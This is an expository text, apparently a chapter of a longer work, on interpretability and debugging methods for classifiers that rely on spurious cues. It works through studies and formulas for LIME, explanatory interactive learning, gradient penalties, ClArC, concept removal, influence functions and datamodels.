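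These classifiers used a short list of words, initially ten, that only the first group could edit. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, those from the group that had only labelled scored 0.94, and those from the first group scored 0.87. Editing explanations made each action more productive, but where labels are quick to produce, a large number of them can improve a classifier more.

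The explanations did help people understand the model. On a 24-point test, those who had seen explanations scored 15.8 on average, and the others scored 10.4. Most of the difference came from words that influenced the classifier without an obvious connection to the topic, so explanations may help people find spurious cues. But a majority in both groups could not answer any question about how the sizes of the two folders affected predictions, even though the explanations included a chart of those sizes. The program uses folder size to estimate how common each class is, which is the quantity that changes in label shift.

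All the messages came from one collection, so the study did not test performance under shift. It also used a model simple enough to show to users almost completely. Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be sound (true to the model) and complete without overwhelming the reader, but they recognised that these aims conflict. Presenting a neural network as a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, and listing only the 10 most important of 10,000 features makes it less complete. Seven years later, Teso and colleagues still knew of no general method that satisfied all the principles of explanatory debugging.

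### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives up some soundness and completeness to be able to explain any classifier. It changes the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results, without using the model's internals.

The first step is to describe the input in terms a person can read. A text is described by the words it contains, and a photograph by its superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The model may use something different, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words. LIME writes the readable description as a list x′ with a 1 for each word or patch.

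LIME then makes altered copies of the input by switching randomly chosen 1s to 0, which deletes those words or greys out those patches. *LIME* (2016), a blog post that accompanied the paper, uses the sentence "I hate this movie", whose copies include "I hate movie" and "I movie". Each copy has a readable description z′ and an actual version z, for which the model f returns a prediction f(z).

Copies that are more like the original count for more. LIME sets their weights with a proximity kernel:

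π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D measures the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Finally, LIME looks for a linear model g, which gives each word or patch a weight and adds up the weights of those present. It chooses the weights that minimise the weighted squared loss

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

with at most K of them different from zero. Checking every possible set of K words would take too long. LIME therefore selects the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and then recalculates the weights of the selected words by least squares. These K words and their weights are the explanation.

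In the blog post's example, a classifier gives a message a 57% probability of being about atheism. The words in the explanation include "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the message's header and have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If the explanation is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's new probability is close to that. Anyone with access to the model can check an explanation this way.

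LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect the influence of words that are redundant with each other. Suppose a classifier gives "atheism" a probability of 0.9 if a message contains either of two header words and 0.1 if it contains neither. If a message contains both, deleting one leaves the probability at 0.9, so a method that deleted only single words would miss them. If LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of the two words, each word receives a weight of 0.40.

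In the same example, the words' weights can depend heavily on σ. If D is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros, each word's weight falls to about 0.22 when σ is 1 and to about 0.01 when σ is 0.5, because the copy without either word hardly counts. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but a reader who saw only the last explanation would conclude that the header words were harmless.

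Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models that people can already read. They trained logistic regression and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, with at most ten words affecting any prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single feature often has no effect. The test gives evidence that LIME works on simple models, but nobody can run it on a large neural network, because the correct list of features is unknown.

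Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases where LIME works poorly. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no individual patch is responsible, so highlighting patches cannot explain the prediction. If the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it well, though LIME can at least measure how badly the formula fits and report that to the reader.

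An explanation can also increase someone's trust in a model after it makes a mistake. Google's Inception network classified a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME's explanation highlighted the fretboard, a feature of both instruments. That is a reasonable mistake, and deleting the fretboard from the training data would be a poor response.

### Choosing which predictions to show

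Each explanation covers one prediction, and reading thousands of them is impractical. LIME's companion method, submodular pick, chooses a small set of explanations that together cover the features the model uses most.

It first runs LIME on all the available examples and puts the weights in a table W, with a row for each example and a column for each word. The importance of word j is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights:

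Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. The method starts with the explanation with the highest coverage and repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most, until it has as many as the person is willing to read. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, but this procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

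Suppose the reader has time for two of four messages. "Posting" appears in the explanations of three of them, and two of those also list "Host". The fourth explanation lists a person's name and the word "church". If every weight is 1, "Posting" has an importance of 1.73, "Host" 1.41 and the other two words 1 each. The method first picks one of the messages with both header words, for a coverage of 3.15. The other two messages with header words would add nothing, so it then picks the fourth, and the reader sees all four words. Two messages chosen at random would cover all four only a third of the time.

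Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that looked equally good on validation data. They added ten artificial features to the review data, each of which appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other during training and validation, but in 10% of both classes in the final test. They then collected pairs of random forests that illustrated underspecification, with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. A simulated user read some explanations from each pair, distrusted any artificial feature in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. The user chose correctly most often with LIME and submodular pick, whose advantage over random selection was largest when the user read only a few explanations.

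The simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight. The experiment shows that the explanations revealed these features, but it doesn't show whether a person would have recognised them as artificial.

### The newsgroup classifier

For their tests with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. The task was to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, scored 94% on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations listed words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as reasons for its predictions. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

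"Posting" alone cannot account for the high score. If the classes were the same size, a rule that assigned every message with the word to atheism and every other message to Christianity would be right about 72% of the time. The classifier must have used other cues too, and some of them were just as useless elsewhere. Removing the headers revealed one of these, the names of people who posted often. Names may be harder to judge than "Posting", because a reader who finds "Paul" in an explanation can't tell from the word alone whether the model has learned about an apostle or a frequent poster.

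People had overlooked these problems for years. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had published classifiers for this task that would not generalise, and that participants in an earlier study had missed the problems even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. People could see the headers in the messages, but without explanations they had little reason to think the headers mattered.

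To measure performance outside the newsgroups, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject. They compared the original classifier with one trained on the same messages after they had removed many of the suspect features by hand.

| Training messages | Held-out messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| **Cleaned by hand** | 88.6% | 69.0% |

As in the 95/90 example, the better model had the lower test score. On the web pages, the original classifier did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. The cleaned one was clearly better, but its accuracy was still almost 20 percentage points lower on web pages than on held-out messages. Some of that gap may come from cues the researchers missed, and some probably comes from ordinary differences between web pages and discussion posts, such as length and vocabulary, which deleting words cannot remove.

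Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of these two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers, and each worker saw explanations of six messages, with six words per explanation. Singh, one of LIME's inventors, reports in the slides *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions* that 89% identified the more trustworthy classifier. Choosing by held-out accuracy would have given the wrong answer. But the workers had an easier task than most developers, because one classifier had already been repaired and they could compare the two side by side.

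### Deleting words

The next experiment is the most direct test of the 2016 proposal, because ordinary people used explanations to repair the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten Mechanical Turk workers the original classifier's explanations for ten messages, with ten words in each, and asked them to mark words the model should not use. They removed each worker's marked words from the training data and retrained, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers then corrected each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250 in the same way. The workers had no experience choosing features for a model, and they could not tailor their deletions to the final test because they did not know about the web pages used in it.

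Accuracy on the web pages rose on average, and the differences between the classifiers shrank from round to round. Using submodular pick to choose which messages to explain worked better than choosing them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the accuracies but didn't give the values. The vertical axis of the corresponding chart in Singh's slides ends at 80%, so the average gain over the original 57.3% was at most about 23 points.

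A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working one after another produced a much better classifier in just under 11 minutes. With submodular pick, they removed about 200 words. They saw at most 300, so they rejected at least two-thirds of the words that the explanations marked as important. Users also agreed considerably on which words to remove, with at least half of them selecting 174 of the 200 and all of them selecting 68.

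This is good evidence that people without technical training can improve a model's performance under a real shift, using only their knowledge of the subject. It is weaker evidence that they needed LIME, because no group of workers deleted words from, say, a plain list of the words most strongly associated with each class. "Posting" would probably have been near the top of such a list, and people might have crossed it out just as readily.

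The newsgroups were also an unusually favourable case, because they contained so many features that the web pages lacked. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, had 25 machine-learning practitioners add and delete phrases in a model that judged whether a text was positive or negative. On average, the changes did not improve performance on held-out data, and their effects looked largely random. Simulations with other datasets, algorithms and training-set sizes gave similar results.

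These findings are compatible with the newsgroup experiment. Wu and colleagues tested their models on data from the same source as the training data. Removing a spurious cue usually lowers the score on such data, as it did by 5.4 points for the hand-cleaned newsgroup classifier. Their participants also saw how each change affected the model's performance on a development set, which may have encouraged them to fit the model to those examples. The study still gives a reason for caution, because people who have no spurious cue to remove will often delete something anyway, and there is no reason to expect this to improve the model.

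### Huskies and wolves

In the husky and wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether explanations help people work out what is wrong with an image classifier. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs. On 60 others, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The participants were 27 graduate students and professors who worked with machine learning, since the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations.

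The participants first saw ten predictions without explanations. The model got eight right, but it classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

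| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the model** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow or background** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second result is more important, because a person has to know what the fault is before choosing a repair. But almost half of the participants had already suspected the snow from the two mistakes alone. No comparison group looked at the same pictures for longer without seeing explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from a second attempt at the question. The researchers had also built the model to fail, using a cue that is easy to see and name, and a flaw that nobody has planted or suspects is harder to find.

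Ribeiro and colleagues never repaired the husky classifier, and the method that had worked for the newsgroup classifier would not have been enough. The newsgroup classifier's features were words, so people could delete exactly what they saw in the explanation. The husky classifier used numbers from an early layer of the Inception network, and none of them simply stood for "snow". *LIMEADE* (2020) treats it as an open question whether a person's advice, given in readable terms, can correct an opaque model that uses different features. It also notes that researchers had often tested methods for taking such advice on artificially biased datasets, where a simple tip like ignoring the lower right corner would solve the problem.

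A developer could instead have used the explanation to decide which photographs to add to the training set. This would have fit the 2016 proposal to change the training data more fully than deleting features did. In the experiments, however, people only deleted features and did not add, relabel or remove any training examples. LIME's explanations also do not identify which examples caused the model's mistake, a problem that researchers later took up with influence functions.

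## The case for letting people correct a model's reasons during training

People repaired the newsgroup classifier by deleting words, but deleting the same pixels from every photograph would not remove the snow, because a pixel may show snow in one picture and a wolf's back in the next. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argue against deleting features even where it is possible, because people's judgements can be imprecise and a feature can be irrelevant in one example but important in another. They prefer to keep doubtful features and discourage the model from using them.

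During training, someone looks at the reason for a prediction and marks what is wrong with it, and the training algorithm uses these marks as well as the labels. The argument for this is strongest when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If a model recognises a wolf by the snow, the label "wolf" only confirms its answer. In the 95/90 example, the background and the shape both pointed to the right class in 855 of 1,000 photographs, so the labels on those photographs cannot show which one the model should use.

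Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built a method around this case called explanatory interactive learning. It extends active learning, in which a model selects the unlabelled examples it would learn most from and a person labels them without seeing the model's predictions or reasons. Their method shows the person both and lets them correct either.

Some evidence suggests that people judge models by their reasons. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) showed 106 people a simulated model whose accuracy rose in stages to 100%. Participants' trust in what the model had learned rose if they saw no explanations or if the explanations came to show the correct rule. It did not rise significantly if the explanations came to show a wrong rule, even though the predictions were the same.

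### Adding altered copies

Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, uses LIME to explain its predictions to a user. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the example that should not have counted. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example with the same label, changes the marked parts at random, adds the copies to the training set and retrains the model.

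Suppose the classifier in the 95/90 example labels a photograph correctly, but LIME shows that it relied on the background. The user marks the background as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds a copy of the photograph with a random background. In these copies, the background agrees with the label half the time, while the shape is as reliable as before. If every training photograph had one copy, the background would agree with the label in 72.5% of the enlarged set and the shape in 90%. The logistic regression would then give the background a weight of 0.97 and the shape a weight of 2.20, so the model would follow the shape whenever the two disagreed. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 90% in deployment and fall from 95% to 90% on the original held-out data.

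The user would need to correct only some of the photographs. With 1,000 photographs in the training set, the two features become equally reliable after 125 copies, and any more make the model favour the shape. Correcting 26 photographs and making five copies of each would be enough on average, although a neural network might memorise those 26 animals.

Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on 70,000 pictures of fashion products in ten classes. They put a small grey patch in one corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a small neural network scored 48% on the test. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The researchers simulated a user who marked every patch without error, so the experiment tested the training method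 but not how well people would use it.

The model also has to be able to follow the correction. On a small artificial problem where two rules both fitted all the labels, the copies steered one type of support vector machine towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type, which was poorly suited to rules that use only a few features.

### Penalising the wrong reason

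Ross and colleagues put the correction into the loss function instead, which avoids having to invent replacement backgrounds. Their method minimises

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The last part keeps the model's parameters θ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

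The middle part penalises wrong reasons. The derivative, known as an input gradient, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if feature d of example n changed slightly. The mask A contains a 1 for each feature a person has marked as irrelevant to that example and a 0 for the rest. The penalty therefore grows with the model's sensitivity to marked features, and examples without marks add nothing to it.

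For the logistic regression in the 95/90 example, the derivative for the background is w(1 − 2p), where w is the background's weight and p is the predicted probability of one of the classes. The model can bring this to zero either by ignoring the background, so that w is 0, or by becoming completely unsure, so that p is always 0.5. This is why λ₁, the strength of the penalty, must not be too high. Ross and colleagues found that a model with an excessive penalty did no better than guessing.

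Validation accuracy is a poor way to choose λ₁ if the validation data contain the cue, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference.

The method uses input gradients because the training algorithm must explain each marked example again every time it changes the model. For images of handwritten digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation on a laptop, and an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images once would take more than a day with LIME and about three seconds with gradients.

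The main test of the repair also used the digits. A small network normally scored 96% on them. After the researchers added grey patches like those in the fashion pictures, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on test images with random patches. Training with every patch marked brought the test score back to that of the network trained without patches.

That required a mask for every image, which was easy because the researchers had added the patches themselves. On a simpler task with tiny coloured images, they needed to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, to switch the network from one rule to another. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training step included some of them.

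Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for cases where nobody knows the right reason. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model that must avoid them, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models, which requires recognising the best reason but not drawing any masks. On the digits, the first alternative model matched the accuracy of a network trained without patches, although some later ones used the patches again.

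### Diseased leaves

Schramowski and colleagues tried the penalty on a scientific problem with a cue that nobody had added deliberately. They wanted to detect a fungal disease of sugar beet from 2,410 hyperspectral images of leaf discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. The images recorded many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. A neural network told healthy discs from infected ones with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task.

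Heatmaps showed that the network recognised infected samples mainly by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the researchers made a mask for each image that covered everything except the leaf. They then retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to a late layer instead of the pixels.

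All the images contained agar, so there was no clean test set. The researchers made one by replacing the background in the test images with a uniform average.

| Background of test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 99% | 95% |
| **Average of the backgrounds** | 81% | 87% |
| **Average of the whole images** | 50% | 82% |

With the last background, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The corrected network also lost accuracy, so it may still have used the background a little, or the altered images may have been harder in other ways. The new heatmaps focused on the leaf as intended, but they are weaker evidence than the altered images because Schramowski and colleagues had chosen the strength of the penalty by looking at heatmaps. They had no images from outside the laboratory, so we don't know how well the network would work in a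 field.

The correction failed on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network consistently ignore the agar. Penalising a bad reason works only if the data contain a good one to replace it, and the researchers attribute the failure to the missing wavelengths, which carried much of the information about the leaf itself.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) object to the approach more generally. A model that stops relying on one wrong reason may start relying on another, and listing every wrong reason is harder than pointing out the right one. They add that the two penalties can pull the model's parameters in opposite directions, so training may slow down or settle on a poor solution. Their own method alternates between improving the model's answers and training an extra layer to make the features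 of the full image resemble those of the part an expert has highlighted.

They trained networks to tell drawings of foxes from drawings of cats, which differed only in whether the head was triangular or round, and then tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 50 training images, ordinary training scored 58.7%, Ross and colleagues' penalty scored 61.6%, and the new method scored 77.2%. With 1,000 images, only a tenth of them foxes, ordinary training did slightly better than both. The new method's advantage is therefore clearest for small datasets, and most of the evidence comes from simple drawings.

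The objection also assumes that someone knows the right reason. Even an expert could not say what an early infection in the sugar beet should look like, but the biologist knew that it would not appear in the agar. Schramowski and colleagues think it is better to rule out wrong reasons in such cases. Tao and Shokri's approach requires less from the expert when the right reason is known and easy to point to, as with two bird species that differ only in the size of their beaks.

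### Correcting a direction inside the network

Marking a region can be ambiguous. Teso and colleagues point out that if a heatmap highlights a red sports car, the model may be relying on the object being a car, being a sports car, or being red. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Delzer and Bender describe in detail, avoids this ambiguity by correcting a concept inside the network.

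Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its activations. To find the direction that represents snow, a researcher collects pictures of wolves with and without it and calculates

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a is the activations and q is 1 for pictures with snow and 0 for the others. Since q has only two values, v is simply the average activations with snow minus the average without. The pictures should all come from one class, because otherwise v would also contain differences between wolves and huskies.

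Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the cue by adding a step after that layer:

h(a) = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

Here v is scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of the pictures without snow. If a picture measures 7 along the snow direction and the average picture without snow measures 2, the first picture's value is changed to 2, and everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The later layers then receive the same amount of "snow" for every picture. Sometimes this works without retraining. A related method, A-ClArC, gives every picture the value typical of pictures with snow, and always needs retraining.

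Projection affects every picture and every class. If the network represents snow and white fur in similar directions, removing one damages the other, and snow may be perfectly good evidence for another class, such as ski slopes. Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) therefore uses a penalty instead:

L_RR = (∇ₐ[m·f(a)] · v)²

This is close to Ross and colleagues' penalty, but it measures how sensitive the network's outputs f are to the snow direction instead of to marked pixels. The list m has one number for each class, and setting a number to 0 leaves that class out of the correction.

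To calculate v, someone must already suspect the cue and know which pictures contain it. Delzer and Bender used a method that sorts heatmaps into clusters, so that a person can label whole clusters instead of single pictures. At least one class must also include pictures both with and without the cue. The husky classifier's training set did not meet this condition because two of its groups were empty.

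### Asking an expert to relabel generated examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) can fill such empty groups. It starts with a training picture, such as a husky on grass, and uses an image generator to change it just enough for the model to predict "wolf". If the model relies on snow, the easiest change is to add some. An expert then decides whether the new picture shows a wolf. If the animal is still a husky, the picture joins the training set with the label "husky", and the model has its first example of a husky in snow. If the generator has turned the animal into a wolf, the method discards the picture, since it would probably belong to a group that is already large. The model then trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

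CAIPI's user must find the irrelevant part of an explanation, whereas CFKD's expert only has to name the animal. The expert's answers also measure progress without relying on biased validation data. As the model improves, the expert should judge that a larger share of the generated pictures have really changed class.

The generator is the difficult part. Noise too faint for a person to notice can often change a network's prediction, but an expert can't identify the cue from a picture altered that way. The generator must therefore make realistic, visible changes, preferably one at a time. With many classes, it would also need to make pictures for many pairs of classes, which could take too much computation. In large experiments, an unbiased model can take the expert's place, and CFKD was the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison. But a developer who already had an unbiased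 model would have little need for the repair.

### Removing concepts and retraining

Concept bottleneck models make corrections easier. They score an image for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then predict the class from those scores, usually with a weighted sum. A person can read the list of concepts and remove "beach" from a bird classifier.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, found that removing spurious concepts was often not enough. Other concepts may still carry information about the background, and a model that relied heavily on "beach" may have little else to use. Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in PIP-Net models, whose concepts are image patches, and Post-hoc CBM models, whose concepts are words. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

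| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| **Concepts removed** | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| **Removed, then ordinary retraining** | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| **Removed, then CBDebug** | 79.4% | 51.9% |

After ordinary retraining, the Post-hoc CBM replaced "beach", "harbor" and "lake" with "water", and "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo". Using the background still helped it fit the training data.

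CBDebug, the researchers' own method, reweights the training images to weaken the link between the removed concepts and the labels. It first measures how strongly each image activates those concepts. A small classifier then learns to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels, in which the two are unrelated. If the classifier gives a probability η that an image's pair is shuffled, the image receives a weight of η/(1 − η) in retraining.

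If the concept scores identified the backgrounds of the Waterbirds images perfectly, the weights would be about 14.7 for a waterbird on land, 5.2 for a landbird on water, 0.8 for a landbird on land and 0.3 for a waterbird on water. With these weights, the background would no longer predict the class. Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water.

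Post-hoc CBM improved a lot, but with two classes, 51.9% is about what guessing would achieve. Results also varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Weighting without the added pictures did slightly better on this model, at 55.6%. Most of the repair therefore came from a statistical correction, and the students contributed by deciding what it should correct for. They agreed on 98% of PIP-Net's concepts for Waterbirds but only 51% of Post-hoc CBM's.

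*Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead used concepts to create new training images. Crowd workers looked at heatmaps for 240 photographs of indoor scenes and named one concept that had misled the model and one that it should have used. For an art studio that the model had mistaken for a museum because of a leather bag, the suggested concept was a camera. An image generator then produced pictures of art studios with cameras. The researchers kept the pictures for which the model's prediction was uncertain and which had little in common with the misleading concepts.

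Adding 1,500 selected images raised accuracy across 12 types of scene from 86.75% to 89.92%. Adding the same number of unselected images slightly lowered it. The gain is in held-out accuracy, so it does not show that the model copes better with shift. A camera also seems hardly more essential to an art studio than a leather bag is to a museum. If people recommend objects that merely tend to occur in a place, the new images could strengthen one spurious cue while weakening another.

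### Who supplies the corrections

Drawing a mask on every image takes much longer than labelling it, and Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many corrections a model will need. The amount of work depends heavily on the cue. One decision about the agar covered all 2,410 leaf images, because software could separate leaf from background. If a cue moves and changes shape, a person would have to mark it in each image. Teso and colleagues argue that users of interactive methods only have to correct the faults they are shown, which is far less work than annotating a whole dataset in advance. Judging concepts takes even less work, since each judgement applies to the whole dataset.

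Enouen and Galhotra also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, which of the Post-hoc CBM's concepts were spurious. After retraining with CBDebug, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 58.3% with the language model's judgements and 51.9% with the students'. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3% with the language model's judgements, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

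Chai and colleagues got the opposite result. They had GPT-4 list ten concepts for each type of scene and generated images from those, which raised accuracy to only 87.42%, compared with 89.92% for the crowd workers' concepts. They suggest that GPT-4 named general objects, such as "computer" for an office, where people wrote "laptop". But GPT-4 was given only the scenes' names, while the workers could see the photographs and heatmaps. The workers' concepts may therefore have done better more because the workers saw the model's mistakes than because they were human. Both language models are also several generations old, and newer ones can inspect images.

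The harder limit is that recognizing some spurious concepts takes specialist knowledge. Enouen and Galhotra told the language model that a concept was spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label because of how the data was collected. That rule works well for beaches in the background of bird photos. It would probably have kept asthma in the pneumonia data, because asthma is a physical attribute of the patient and the rule doesn't include what the doctors knew about hospital care.

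## The case for tracing errors back to training examples

A heatmap can show a developer that the husky classifier relied on snow, but not which training photographs led it to do so or which ones to remove. Training-data attribution traces errors to training examples, so it seems more direct when the repair will be a change to the training data.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, noted that methods like LIME explain predictions in terms of the model but don't explain where the model came from. They asked how a prediction would change if a particular example had not been in the training set. Leave-one-out retraining answers this by removing the example and training the model again, but doing so for each of 20,000 examples takes 20,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the change in the prediction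 after a single run.

### How influence functions work

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss on n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. The new parameters minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so at the new parameters

∇R + ε ∇L(z) = 0

Let Δ be the change in the parameters. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, so after a small change it is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Substituting this and solving for Δ gives

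Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

To find the effect on a test case, multiply by the gradient of its loss. The influence of z on the test loss, per unit of extra weight, is therefore

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the test loss by about −I/n. If this change is negative, the example was harming the prediction.

An example is a model with a single parameter, which predicts the same length of hospital stay for everyone. Its loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is the mean and H is 1. If ten patients stayed five days on average and one of them stayed 14, the gradient for that patient is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing the patient will change the mean by −0.9 days, and the true change is −1. With 1,000 patients, the two numbers would agree to within 0.1%.

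For larger models, the formula has two advantages over looking for training examples that resemble the test case. Examples that the model fits badly have larger gradients, so outliers count for more. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples, because a parameter moves further when few of them constrain it. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian in a task with handwritten digits, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise another 7, although many were actually harmful.

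A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient without writing out the Hessian. They needed to do this only once per test case. For logistic regression, the estimates closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86.

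### Four children in a hospital dataset

To test whether influence could reveal a mismatch between training and test data, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, each described by 127 features. Only 24 were children under ten, and three of them had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The model trained on the remaining patients misclassified many of the children in the test set.

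Reading the model's coefficients, as Caruana and colleagues had done with the asthma rule, did not expose the problem. The feature that marked a patient as a child had a fairly large coefficient, but 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. Koh and Liang then picked a child whom the model had misclassified and calculated the influence of every training example on that prediction. The four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential example. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the one who had not made it better. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of changing an example's features, showed that the "child" feature accounted for much of this influence.

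The scores located the fault but did not show how to repair it. Deleting the three harmful examples would leave the model with one child to learn from. It would be better to collect more records of children or, in this case, to restore the 20 that the researchers had removed. Koh and Liang did not test a repair. They also knew which fault they had planted, and they started from a child the model had misclassified.

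### Finding wrong labels

The repair is clearer when the fault is a wrong label. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, so some spam was labeled legitimate and some legitimate email was labeled spam. They simulated a person who checked the emails one at a time and corrected any wrong label. To decide the order, they calculated each email's influence on its own loss, which estimates how badly the model would do on that email if it had not trained on it. This calculation needs no test data. Checking the most influential emails first restored the model's accuracy with fewer checks than starting with those with the highest training loss or checking in random order.

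*INFFEED* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea to reduce human labelling for tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm. A model labelled a large set of new texts, and the researchers trained a fresh model on those labels. They looked for texts that harmed its predictions on validation data, had people check only those, and repeated this until no such texts remained. People checked only about one text in 1,000, and the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels. These results concern label quality, however, and neither study tested its corrected model on data from a new source.

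### Predicting a model's output from its training set

Influence functions consider a tiny change in the weight of one example. A spurious cue usually comes from many examples, so its repair needs a larger change. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured the effects of larger changes by brute force. They trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, giving each network a different random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded how strongly each network preferred the correct class to the best alternative. This quantity is the margin. They then fitted a formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training images the network had seen:

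margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ (summed over the training images i that were included)

This method is close to LIME's, with training examples in place of words. Like LIME, it uses Lasso to keep the number of nonzero weights small. Although training a neural network is complex, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99.

The weights also showed how few training examples some predictions depended on. For half of the test images, Ilyas and colleagues could cause a misclassification by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the total. Changing the labels of 35 images had the same effect.

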